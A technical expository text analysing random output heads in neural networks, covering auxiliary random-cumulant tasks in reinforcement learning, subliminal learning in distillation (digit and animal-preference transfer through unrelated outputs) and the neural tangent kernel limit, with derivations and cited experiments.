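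The policies also average out, so if each head predicts the value of a randomly chosen deterministic policy, the average is the policy that picks every action with equal probability. The rewards stay separate, because the limiting equation contains $\sum_i R_i \varepsilon_i^\top$, where $R_i$ denotes the expected rewards under policy i and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent Gaussian vectors of variance 1/L. The final features can therefore span up to L directions. The summary table in the 2021 paper replaces these rewards with their average, which is correct only if all policies have the same expected rewards.

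The averaging disappears if each group's weights start in their own subspace, perpendicular to those of the other groups. Let $\Pi_i$ be the projection onto the subspace of group i, and scale the weights so that the group's part of the head matrix tends to $\Pi_i$. Multiplying the feature equation by $\Pi_j$ removes every group except j, so $\Phi \Pi_j$ decays according to $I - \gamma_j P$ alone. The network behaves like L separate networks that share out the K features, so each task gets fewer features and there can be at most K tasks.

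Equal averaging also requires heads of equal size, because a head affects the features through $w_m w_m^\top$. Trained heads do not stay equal in size. The value of a constant reward is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so heads with long horizons need larger weights. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) analyses a small model of trained heads that share one feature direction. With the settings of the paper's Atari experiments, a head with γ = 0.99 contributes 11.6 times as much to the feature update near the solution as one with γ = 0.9, so the task with the longest horizon dominates.

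Their remedy is to use four separate networks with discount factors from 0.75 to 0.99. Each network passes its features to the next, but no gradient flows back. On 57 Atari games, this agent reached a mean score of 1.06, where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Letting the gradients flow back lowered the score by 0.10, giving all four networks a discount factor of 0.99 lowered it by 0.06, and using a single wider network with the same number of parameters lowered it by 0.13. Using different horizons therefore helped. Keeping their gradients separate also helped, as the subspace argument suggests, although the cause in this model is dominance rather than averaging.

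### Letting the heads learn

With frozen heads, training removes on average only a fraction K/M of the squared error in predicting the random targets, as it does with a shared reward. Most agents train their heads. Tang and Munos study the opposite extreme from frozen heads, in which the heads learn so fast that they are always at the temporal-difference solution for the current features.

Let R be the n by M matrix whose columns are the cumulants. If all states count equally, the K by M matrix of head weights is then

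$$w = B\,\Phi^\top R, \qquad B = \left(\Phi^\top (I - \gamma P)\,\Phi\right)^{-1}.$$

The head weights now depend on the cumulants, which changes the type of limit. The sum of products $R w^\top$ becomes $R R^\top \Phi B^\top$, so the cumulants enter the feature equation only through $R R^\top = \sum_m r_m r_m^\top$, which is quadratic in them and follows the law of large numbers. If the cumulants have variance 1/M in each state, $R R^\top$ tends to the identity as M grows. (Tang and Munos state a variance proportional to 1/√M, but their proof uses 1/M.) Many random cumulants therefore have a deterministic effect on the features when the heads are fast, rather than the random effect they have when the heads are frozen.

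Fast heads prevent collapse in a different way, by keeping the lengths of the feature columns and the angles between them constant, whatever the rewards are. At the temporal-difference solution, the prediction errors are perpendicular to every feature column, since otherwise the heads would still be changing. The features move along combinations of these errors, so each column moves at right angles to all the columns. If all rewards are zero, the heads are zero too and the features do not move. Random cumulants are therefore not needed to keep the features apart, but they determine where the features go.

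Tang and Munos prove that the trace of $\Phi^\top \Psi \Phi$ never decreases during training if P is symmetric and $R R^\top = I$. If the columns of $\Phi$ start perpendicular and with length 1, the trace is largest when they span the K leading eigenvectors of P. For a single feature of length 1 in the two-state example, the trace equals 10 cos²θ + 3.57 sin²θ, where θ is the angle to the constant vector. The feature turns until θ is zero, unless it starts exactly at 90°. With frozen heads, it ends at a random angle.

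The proof does not guarantee that the features reach the maximum, because they can stop changing at any K-dimensional subspace that P maps into itself, including one spanned by the wrong eigenvectors. In *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Le Lan and colleagues show that the wrong subspaces are unstable, so a small disturbance moves the features away from them. Their theorem allows any P with a full set of real eigenvectors, but it assumes equal weights for all states and one head per state, whose cumulant is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. They present it as a step towards a convergence proof.

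Complex eigenvalues can prevent the features from converging. For example, when an agent visits three states in a fixed cycle, two features keep rotating indefinitely. Le Lan and colleagues show that this does not harm later value prediction, because all the subspaces the features pass through are equally good for it on average over random rewards.

Another theorem by Tang and Munos does not require the heads to learn fast. It applies to reversible environments, in which the agent moves from x to y as often as from y to x in the long run. In these environments, training features and heads together is gradient descent on a weighted value error, so this error never increases, whatever the two learning rates are. The theorem covers only the predictions, not which features produce them. For neural networks, Li and colleagues measure how much feature learning adds to one training step. In their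 constructed environments with d-dimensional observations, updating hidden weights and heads together gives a response to the useful signal 2(d + 1) times as large as updating only the heads.

### How many random targets are enough

The condition $R R^\top = I$ requires at least as many cumulants as states, because a sum of M terms $r_m r_m^\top$ has rank at most M. Far fewer worked in simulations by Tang and Munos, who compared 1, 2, 4 and 8 cumulants in 100 random environments with 30 states, using two features. More cumulants gave faster progress and a higher final value of the trace, normalised so that 1 is the maximum for a symmetric P. According to the figure caption, four cumulants are enough for very good features, while according to the text, eight are enough for a normalised value above 0.8. The environments violated the symmetry assumption, so the result is more general than the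 theorem in that respect. But the cumulants had to single out only two directions because there were two features, and the number required may well grow with the number of features K.

Le Lan and colleagues study heads that have Gaussian cumulants and train on the true values instead of their own predictions. The learned features then span the K leading left singular vectors of ΨR. The paper bounds the expected distance between this subspace and the span of the K leading left singular vectors of Ψ, measured as the sine of an angle. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{M-K}$, and it is smaller when the singular values of Ψ fall quickly after the K-th.

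For one feature in the two-state example and 102 heads, the bound is about 0.13. A direct estimate of the expected distance is about 0.03, so the bound is loose here, as Chebyshev's inequality was for the head matrix.

The distribution of the cumulants also affects the error. Le Lan and colleagues trained five features on a four-room grid with temporal-difference targets and compared several distributions. Gaussian cumulants gave the largest error for every number of heads. Scaling each cumulant to length 1 reduced the error, and cumulants that were also perpendicular to one another gave the smallest error once there were enough heads. All these choices have roughly the same covariance up to scale, so a theory that depends only on the limit of $R R^\top$ does not distinguish between them. They differ in how closely $R R^\top$ matches its limit at finite M.

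Cumulants derived from the environment's transitions did better still. Le Lan and colleagues used the learned features to start a new agent on the four-room grid and on Mountain Car, a simple control problem, and the two best methods both used such cumulants.

### The Atari experiments of 2020 to 2023

Lyle and Rowland tested random cumulants on Atari video games. Their base agent was Double DQN, a 2016 method in which a neural network learns the value of each action from screen images. They compared it with three versions that had many extra heads. In the first, the extra heads predicted random cumulants. In the second, an ensemble, all heads predicted the real value. The third, random ensemble mixtures, trained random combinations of the heads. They also included QR-DQN, which predicts the distribution of future rewards.

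The games were Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, MsPacman, Seaquest and Q\*bert, along with a sparse version of Pong that hid the negative rewards from the agent. Random cumulants generally did well when rewards were sparse, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. They also improved scores in the games with frequent rewards, which Lyle and Rowland had not expected, but training was unstable in Seaquest. The evidence on sparse rewards comes from only two games, because no agent learned to play the sparse versions of the other three.

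Lyle and Rowland also varied the number of heads, and the effect differed among the three methods with extra heads. They compared game scores, not features, so the results do not test the limit directly.

The cumulants in these experiments did not have Σ = I. A second network with random, fixed weights computed M numbers φ(x) from each screen x, and the cumulants were the change in these numbers from one step to the next, multiplied by 100. A constant function does not change between steps, so this choice removes the constant direction. In the two-state example, if the values of φ are independent standard normals and the factor of 100 is left out, the final features have variance 0 along (1, 1) and about 0.51 along (1, −1), compared with 100 and 12.8 when Σ = I. Theorem 4.3 still applies, with a different Σ, but the game scores are not evidence that random cumulants work by making features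 smooth.

Dabney, Barreto and colleagues introduced the cumulant task in *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) and ran it on 57 Atari games. It did worse overall than their other auxiliary tasks, such as predicting the values of the agent's past policies, but it did best in some games where exploration is especially difficult. They suggested that random cumulants help most when the real reward is sparse, which fits the result in Montezuma's Revenge.

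Tang and Munos found only a marginal gain over a tuned DQN on 15 games. They tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 random rewards, and 16 did slightly better than the others, so performance did not improve steadily towards the many-head limit. Raising the learning rate of the heads, which brings the agent closer to their theory, usually made it worse. They explain that the heads then do most of the learning, which leaves the shared layers with a weaker training signal.

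### Auxiliary heads in 2025 and 2026

These agents are several years old, but researchers still add prediction heads to shape shared features. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats heads of this kind as a standard method that helps when rewards are sparse, because the agent can learn from predictions before it finds any reward. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses auxiliary heads for sparse rewards and drops them after training.

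*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an agent with an extra head that predicts the network's own next features. This head was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The proposed explanation is that it preserves information when the reward is uninformative and interferes when the reward is sufficient. Dabney and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for random cumulants.

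*Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test of random targets. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns to predict its own features of the next observation. It is prone to collapse because it can predict perfectly by mapping every observation to the same point. Yu and colleagues add a head that predicts some function of the observation. They prove that, in deterministic environments, if both losses reach zero, two observations get different features whenever they differ in the function's value or in what happens later.

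In the experiment, images showed between zero and eight objects, and actions added or removed one object. When the head predicted a reward for one particular count, the features formed nine clusters, one for each count. When it predicted 256 fixed random combinations of the pixels, the features did not collapse, as in Theorem 4.3, but they did not group by count. They also kept details irrelevant to the count, such as the positions of the objects.

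Practical systems often use targets related to the task. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a winning entry in a robotics competition, uses heads that predict success, completion and the scene 30 frames ahead. Gradients from all of these heads reach the shared network, and small loss weights keep them from dominating its training. In the frozen-head limit, by contrast, the features depend only on the random targets and not on the real task.

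## Copying a network through its random output heads

In the previous section, random targets shaped the features that the heads share. If a trained network supplies the targets instead, a second network can gain some of the first network's ability on a task through heads unrelated to that task. The head matrix $W_M$ again determines what training signal reaches the features.

### The digit experiment

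Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they named subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. It arises in distillation, which means training one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Their simplest demonstration uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has ten class heads, one per digit, and a few extra heads whose outputs have no assigned meaning. All the heads take the same features as input.

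The teacher learns to label digits through its class heads, while its extra heads keep their random starting weights. The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise. Its training includes no digits or labels and leaves its class heads unchanged, yet it can classify digits afterwards.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with three extra heads on 256 features. The students' accuracy averaged 55% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

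### One update, step by step

Cloud and colleagues proved that when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small training step never moves the student's weights against the direction in which the teacher's weights moved. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) follows this effect through to the class outputs, where the sum over heads appears.

Let g(x) be the K features of image x. The matrix C has ten rows, one for each class head, and H has M rows, one for each extra head, so $H^\top H = \sum_m w_m w_m^\top = W_M$. The matrix J(x) contains the derivative of each feature of x with respect to each weight of the earlier layers.

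The teacher takes one gradient step of size $\eta_T$ on a digit image x. Let e be the column that has 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, minus the network's predicted probabilities. For the usual classification loss, the step changes the earlier weights by

$$\Delta\theta_T = \eta_T\, J(x)^\top C^\top e .$$

On a noise image u, the teacher's extra outputs therefore change by approximately $H J(u)\,\Delta\theta_T$. The student still has the starting weights, so this change is exactly the gap that it has to close. One step of size η on half the squared gap gives

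$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\, J(u)^\top H^\top H J(u)\,\Delta\theta_T = \eta\, J(u)^\top W_M\, J(u)\,\Delta\theta_T .$$

The student's class outputs for the digit x then change by $C J(x)\,\Delta\theta_S$. With the K by K matrix $A = J(x) J(u)^\top$, this equals

$$\Delta z = \eta\,\eta_T\; C A\, W_M A^\top C^\top e .$$

The student's loss on x falls, to first order, by the product of e and Δz:

$$e^\top \Delta z = \eta\,\eta_T \sum_{m=1}^{M} (w_m^\top v)^2, \qquad v = A^\top C^\top e .$$

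Every head contributes a squared term, so no head can push the student away from the correct digit. The terms are squares because the teacher and student start with the same C, H and J. If their starting weights differ, the factors to the left and right of $W_M$ don't match, and the sum can have either sign.

The rank of $W_M$ is at most M, so with few heads a noise image conveys nothing about most of the K feature directions. If the head entries are independent with mean 0 and variance σ², then $W_M/M$ tends to σ²I as M grows, by the same argument as for frozen heads. In this limit, a noise image conveys all K directions equally well.

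Real training takes many steps on many images. Li and colleagues split the resulting update into a part that keeps the symmetric form and two other parts, one from the drift of J during training and one from the teacher's steps on other digits. They assume, without proof, that these two parts are noise that averages out. Kitkana and Arora provide some support for this assumption. The student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification on 78% of steps, although the average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075. When they removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

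### Which weights have to match

Li and colleagues tested the derivation on a network with one hidden layer, K = 100 features and M = 20 extra heads. The teacher reached 96.4% accuracy.

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher, all trained | 75.16% |
| Same starting weights, heads frozen | 73.11% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, features frozen | 8.37% |
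| No training | 8.37% |

Freezing the heads barely reduces the transfer, so it happens through the features, as the formula implies. The last two rows must agree because the student's digit predictions cannot change when the features are frozen and the class head is left unchanged, however the extra heads are trained.

Li and colleagues conclude from the third row that a shared initialisation is strictly necessary, but their different initialisation replaces the earlier layers, the extra heads and the class heads together. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) had already changed these parts separately, in a network with two hidden layers and 256 features. New random weights in both hidden layers weakened the transfer, but enough extra heads restored it. Replacing the extra heads with new random ones nearly destroyed the transfer, and replacing the class heads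 kept accuracy at chance for every M.

The class heads matter so much because the student's training never changes them. The student has to learn features that already work with its untrained class heads, and only the teacher's features do. Its earlier layers can start anywhere, provided that matching the extra outputs brings its features close enough to the teacher's. Transfer survived even when Brockers and colleagues replaced the student with a convolutional network that shared only the heads with the teacher. The derivation above does not cover these cases, because it assumes that J is the same in both networks. A shared start is therefore sufficient for the guarantee about the first step, but it is not necessary for transfer.

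### Why ten heads do nearly as well as a hundred

Li and colleagues then varied the number of heads, M, from 1 to 100. With both losses, accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off between 5 and 10 heads. Even the students with the most heads reached only about 83% accuracy, well below the teacher's.

At this plateau, $W_M$ is far from the identity. With K = 100 and M = 10, it has rank 10 and maps a 90-dimensional subspace to zero. Its typical distance from the matching multiple of the identity is about √(K/M) = 3.2 times the size of that multiple. At M = 100, the end of the sweep, the ratio is still about 1, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 10,000 heads. These networks therefore have too few heads for the law of large numbers to explain the plateau, which must have another cause.

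The task itself limits the useful directions v. The ten entries of e always sum to zero, so the vectors $C^\top e$ span at most nine dimensions. In a network with a single hidden layer of max(0, z) units, A is a diagonal matrix with the entry 1 + x·u for every unit that is active on both images and 0 for every other unit. For a given pair of images, the useful directions v therefore span at most nine dimensions out of 100, and nine or more random heads respond to all of them with probability 1.

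The heads do not respond equally to these directions, but they don't need to. For Gaussian heads and one fixed direction, the sum of squares has a relative standard deviation of √(2/M), whatever K is. With ten heads that is 45%, so the network learns some useful directions faster than others but reverses none of them. The frozen heads of Lyle and Rowland behaved the same way, aligning the features with the leading eigenvectors long before their clock speeds became equal.

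The bound on the rank also applies to only one noise image at a time. Another noise image activates a different set of hidden units, so the same head tests a different combination of features. Brockers and colleagues reached 83% accuracy with a single extra head by using a very large number of noise images, though accuracy fell when they used even more. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, adding heads raised accuracy until it levelled off at about 29%.

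zroe1 gave an informal version of the rank argument in *zroe1's shortform*, a forum post, and described the ideas there as speculative. In a digit network with 256 features, the number of directions that stood out in the last hidden layer after training was roughly the number of extra outputs. The additional directions that varied noise makes available may therefore be weak in a short training run.

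Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured coverage directly. They linearised a network around its starting weights and computed the smallest weight change that would reproduce the teacher's new extra outputs on all the noise images. With 6 extra heads, 128 features and 102,400 noise images, this change contained about 93% of the teacher's progress on digits. Those images give 614,400 numbers to match, six times the number of weights in the network, although $W_M$ has rank 6.

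However, even a large number of outputs may not expose the relevant change in the teacher. In a second experiment, Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in a set of clothing images, and the student matched only the teacher's ordinary digit outputs on 5,000 digit images. In a network with four hidden units, those 50,000 outputs exposed about 45% of the relevant change, and the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher. Two small convolutional networks passed on almost none of the swap. Digit outputs on digit images evidently constrain the weights in the wrong directions to pass it on.

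Li and colleagues found that uniform and Gaussian noise gave better transfer than real digits. They give a different explanation for this, that A is close to zero for structured images. That does not fit their network, because the factor 1 + x·u is not small for two similar digits, and the two images activate many of the same units. The noise images more plausibly helped because they were more varied.

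Transfer eventually fails when K grows and M stays fixed. Brockers and colleagues kept ten extra heads and raised the number of features to up to 10,000, with teacher and student starting from identical weights. The teacher stayed accurate, while the student's accuracy first improved and then collapsed. Gradient noise, which grows with K, turned the student's extra heads away from the teacher's. Freezing the extra heads greatly slowed the decline.

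### Vocabulary matrices as heads

Cloud and colleagues' main result is about language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls.

Li and colleagues apply their formula to language models. A language model's last layer multiplies its K hidden numbers by a vocabulary matrix with one row per token, so each token acts as a head. The number of tokens M (32,000 to 128,000) is much larger than K (a few thousand). Li and colleagues conclude from the law of large numbers that $W_M$ is close to a multiple of the identity, and they describe the vocabulary as a lossless filter.

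The law of large numbers requires the rows to be independent draws, or nearly so, and the limit is a multiple of the identity only if the entries within a row are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A vocabulary matrix may meet these conditions before training, but each training step changes its rows in ways that depend on the text and on the other rows. Brockers and colleagues cite a finding that the angles between tokens are similar across related models of different sizes, which would not happen with independent random draws. If the trained rows resemble draws from some distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, their average product tends to Σ, which can be far from the identity. Li and colleagues report no measurement of a trained matrix that would show how far.

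At these sizes, even an untrained matrix stretches some directions more than others. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden numbers, √(K/M) is about 0.36, so the stretching factors of $W_M/M$ range from about 0.41 to 1.84 times their mean.

The loss adds another difficulty. Li and colleagues derived $W_M$ for squared error, but language models train on probabilities. For a student that starts close to its teacher, the matrix in the middle is then

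$$\sum_m p_m\, w_m w_m^\top - \bar w\,\bar w^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_m p_m w_m,$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of token m. When the text is a list of numbers, a small set of tokens takes most of the probability, and the rest of the vocabulary hardly counts. The effective number of heads at each position is much smaller than the vocabulary.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found similar evidence in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They distilled a preference for bears between copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and varied how many of the teacher's most probable tokens they kept in the loss. Transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens at each position and weaker with all 50,304. When they removed 43 animal names from the loss, transfer dropped sharply but did not vanish. Part of the signal in this setting therefore travels through the outputs that express the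 preference, a route the digit experiment excludes by design.

A weaker form of Li and colleagues' claim may still hold. If the trained vocabulary matrix has rank K, no hidden direction is lost completely, and the digit experiments suggest that transfer needs only the directions that matter.

### Hidden dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B

Li and colleagues also ran experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 3,584 hidden numbers at each token. They prompted a teacher to love cats and trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher.

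To look for a counterpart to the sweep over heads, they then trained a new student to match the teacher's last hidden layer on only k of its 3,584 coordinates, chosen at random. The student named cats about 6% of the time with k = 1, 50 to 63% of the time with k between 2 and 5, and about 88% of the time with k = 500, close to the teacher's 90.1%.

Each visible coordinate is one of the K features, not a head. Adding a head adds a term to the sum over M and leaves K fixed. The mask corresponds to a matrix H whose rows come from the identity matrix, so $H^\top H$ is diagonal with k ones and K − k zeros. It becomes exactly the identity at k = K, with no averaging over random weights. The masked loss bypasses the vocabulary matrix, so the experiment cannot test whether that matrix is a lossless filter. It does test the rank limit, and as in the digit experiments, a low rank can be enough.

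*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why so few coordinates are enough in this model. A preference of this kind was found to correspond mainly to one direction in the model's internal activity, and removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer. A single direction generally has a component along most coordinates, so a handful of them can reveal it. This doesn't explain why one coordinate did so much worse than two.

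Researchers disagree about how much the effect in language models depends on the training method and on a shared initialisation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through low-rank changes to its weights. Blank and colleagues saw the effect only when they combined low-rank training with an adaptive optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight. Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia-160M without either.

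Transfer also occurred between models with different starting weights, though it was much weaker when the student trained on number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. When students trained directly on the teacher's probabilities, those that came from the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage.

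## Hidden units as heads, summed with 1/√M: the kernel limit

So far, the sum over heads has affected only the training signal that reaches the shared features. In a network with one output and a layer of M hidden units, the prediction itself is a sum over heads:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m\, \sigma(v_m^\top x).$$

The nonlinear function σ is the activation function. The output weight $a_m$ and the entries of the input weights $v_m$ start as independent draws from N(0, 1), and training updates all of them. As M grows, the output before training becomes Gaussian, and the equation governing training becomes deterministic.

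### The untrained network as a random function

For a fixed input x, the M terms of the sum are independent and identically distributed. Their mean is zero, because $a_m$ has mean zero and is independent of $v_m$. By the central limit theorem, f(x) therefore converges in distribution to a Gaussian. The vector version of the theorem covers any finite set of inputs at once, and the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is

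$$Q(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(v^\top x)\,\sigma(v^\top x')\right].$$

A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Radford Neal showed in 1996 that a randomly initialised network with one hidden layer, scaled by 1/√M, converges to a Gaussian process as its width M grows. According to *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), his argument requires a bounded activation function and output weights with a common finite variance. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) require only that the activation function σ has a bounded slope, which allows max(0, z).

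Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, calculates how a finite network deviates from the limit. The covariance equals Q at every M, and the first deviation is in the fourth moment and shrinks as 1/M. With max(0, z) units, the ratio of the fourth moment to the squared variance is 3 + 15/M, or 3.15 at 100 units, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

Deeper networks need a further step, because all units in the second hidden layer take the same first-layer values as input and so are not independent at finite width. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the premise of the central limit theorem holds only approximately after the first layer. Jacot and colleagues first hold the first-layer values fixed. The input to each second-layer unit is then a sum of Gaussian weights times fixed numbers, which is exactly Gaussian and independent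 of the other units. Its covariance is an average over the first-layer units, and by the law of large numbers this average tends to a constant. In the limit, the covariance no longer depends on the particular first-layer values, so the units are independent Gaussians even when those values are not held fixed.

Repeating the argument for each layer gives the Gaussian process for deep networks that *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) also derives from the central limit theorem. In their proof, Jacot and colleagues send the layer widths to infinity one after another. They expect the result to hold when all widths grow together but do not prove it.

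### The kernel as an average over units

Suppose the network trains by gradient flow on the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$ over n training points. Let $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on point i. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes as

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Theta_M(x, x_i)\, r_i, \qquad \Theta_M(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

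where θ stands for all the weights. Jacot and colleagues named $\Theta_M$ the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly a weight change that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x.

The derivative of f(x) with respect to $a_m$ is $\sigma(v_m^\top x)/\sqrt{M}$, and the derivative with respect to $v_m$ is $a_m \sigma'(v_m^\top x)\, x/\sqrt{M}$. Multiplying and adding gives

$$\Theta_M(x, x') = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[\sigma(v_m^\top x)\,\sigma(v_m^\top x') + a_m^2\, \sigma'(v_m^\top x)\,\sigma'(v_m^\top x')\; x^\top x'\right].$$

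The output has a factor of 1/√M. The kernel multiplies two derivatives of the output, so it has a factor of 1/M. At the start of training, the kernel is therefore an average of M independent, identically distributed terms, and by the law of large numbers it converges in probability to their mean, Θ(x, x′), as M grows. The same happened with frozen small heads, where the linear sum stayed random and the quadratic sum converged to a constant.

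For σ = max(0, z) and inputs of length 1, the limit depends only on the angle φ between the two inputs:

$$\Theta(\varphi) = \frac{\sin\varphi + 2(\pi - \varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 at 60°, 0.16 at 90° and 0 for opposite inputs.

Jacot and colleagues show that the limiting kernel of a deep network can be computed layer by layer using $\Theta^{(l+1)} = \Theta^{(l)}\,\dot{Q}^{(l+1)} + Q^{(l+1)}$, where $\dot{Q}$ is defined like $Q$ but with σ′ in place of σ. The second term comes from training the top layer of weights, and the first comes from training all the layers below it.

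### How many units the starting kernel needs

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of each kernel entry. With max(0, z) and inputs of length 1, one unit's contribution to an entry has a variance of at most 4, so the entry has a variance of at most 4/M. The probability that it misses its limit by ε or more is then at most 4/(Mε²). Summing this bound over the n² entries for n training points, as for the head matrix, gives

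$$P\left(\text{some entry is off by at least } \varepsilon\right) \le \frac{4n^2}{M\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 100 training points, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this requires 80 million units. The Gaussian approximation, with the same sum over entries, gives an estimate of about 8,300.

Analysing training requires bounds on the eigenvalues of the n by n kernel matrix rather than on its entries. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix. If every entry is within ε of its limit, every eigenvalue is within nε of its limit. By the bound above, $16n^4/(\lambda_0^2\delta)$ units are therefore enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2 with probability 1 − δ. Bounding the sum of the expected squared errors of all entries, instead of the worst entry's error, reduces this to $16n^2/(\lambda_0^2\delta)$.

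Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, improves the dependence on δ with a sharper inequality, matrix Bernstein, which bounds the largest eigenvalue of a sum of independent, bounded random matrices. The required width is then of order $n^2 \log(n/\delta)/\lambda_0^2$, so higher confidence requires little extra width. The inequality also needs an estimate of the variance, usually obtained by squaring the largest possible contribution of a unit. Zhu instead used the actual second moment of the contributions, estimated by simulation for σ = tanh. For 16 points, a tolerance of 0.3 and 99% confidence, the sufficient width fell from about 400,000 to a median of 8,900, and for 32 points from 1.7 million to 16,800.

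*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with high probability, the error is of order $\sqrt{\ln M / M}$ simultaneously over a whole grid of inputs, not only at the training points.

### Why the kernel hardly changes during training

All these bounds apply to the kernel before training. Training makes the units depend on one another, but the kernel stays close to its starting value because no single unit moves far.

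Under gradient flow, the input weights of unit m obey

$$\frac{dv_m}{dt} = -\frac{a_m}{\sqrt{M}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \sigma'(v_m^\top x_i)\, x_i,$$

and the equation for $a_m$ has the same factor of 1/√M. If σ and σ′ are bounded, the speed of each unit is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n/M}\,\lVert r \rVert$.

The distance a unit moves depends on how long the errors last. The error vector satisfies $dr/dt = -\Theta_M r$. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of $\Theta_M$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$, the errors shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}$. Integrating the unit's speed over all time then bounds its total movement by a constant times $\sqrt{n}\,\lVert r(0)\rVert/(\lambda_0\sqrt{M})$. Each unit therefore moves by at most order $1/\sqrt{M}$ however long training lasts, and so does its contribution to the kernel. The kernel is an average of these contributions, so it also changes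 by at most order $1/\sqrt{M}$.

The output still changes by order 1, even though each unit moves only by order 1/√M. With the factor of 1/√M in front of the sum, each unit's movement changes the output by order 1/M. All units respond to the same errors, so these M changes add up instead of cancelling as the terms do at initialisation.

The argument looks circular, because the errors shrink only if the kernel stays close to its starting value, and the bound on the kernel's drift assumes that the errors shrink. To resolve this, consider the first time at which the drift reaches λ₀/4. Up to that moment the errors have shrunk as required, so the bound on the drift holds. If M is large enough, that bound is below λ₀/4, which contradicts the choice of the moment. The drift therefore never reaches λ₀/4. The condition on M is

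$$M \ge C\, \frac{n^3\, \lVert r(0)\rVert^2}{\lambda_0^4},$$

which grows like n⁴/λ₀⁴ if the typical error per training point is of order 1.

Zhu proved this result in the proof-checking language Lean for networks with one hidden layer and smooth, bounded activation functions. By this theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gradient flow exists, is unique and reduces the squared error at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0 t/2}$.

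Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the kernel's drift is at most of order 1/√M, but they measured a drift closer to 1/M when they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 digit images for about 131,000 steps. For one hidden layer, symmetry explains the difference. To first order, the change in a unit's contribution to the kernel changes sign when $a_m$ does, and $a_m$ is as likely to be positive as negative. Each change is of order 1/√M, but the changes largely cancel in the average.

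The random error of the starting kernel is of order 1/√M, so it exceeds the kernel's drift during training. Lee and colleagues could therefore predict the training of a finite network more accurately from its own starting kernel than from the infinite-width one.

Jacot and colleagues observed the kernel growing visibly within 200 steps in a network with 500 units per layer, while at 10,000 units it stayed almost fixed. A larger kernel acts like a larger learning rate, which may explain why their narrower networks learned faster.

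### The linear equation and its solution

With a fixed kernel, training obeys a linear differential equation. Let Θ also denote the n by n matrix of limiting kernel values between training inputs, and let k(x) be the column of kernel values between x and each training input. Then

$$r(t) = e^{-\Theta t}\, r(0), \qquad f_t(x) = f_0(x) - k(x)^\top\, \Theta^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\Theta t}\right) r(0).$$

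As training time t grows, the training errors go to zero and the network becomes a kernel regression, a classical method that predicts by weighting the training targets according to similarity. Here the architecture and the initialisation distribution determine the similarity measure.

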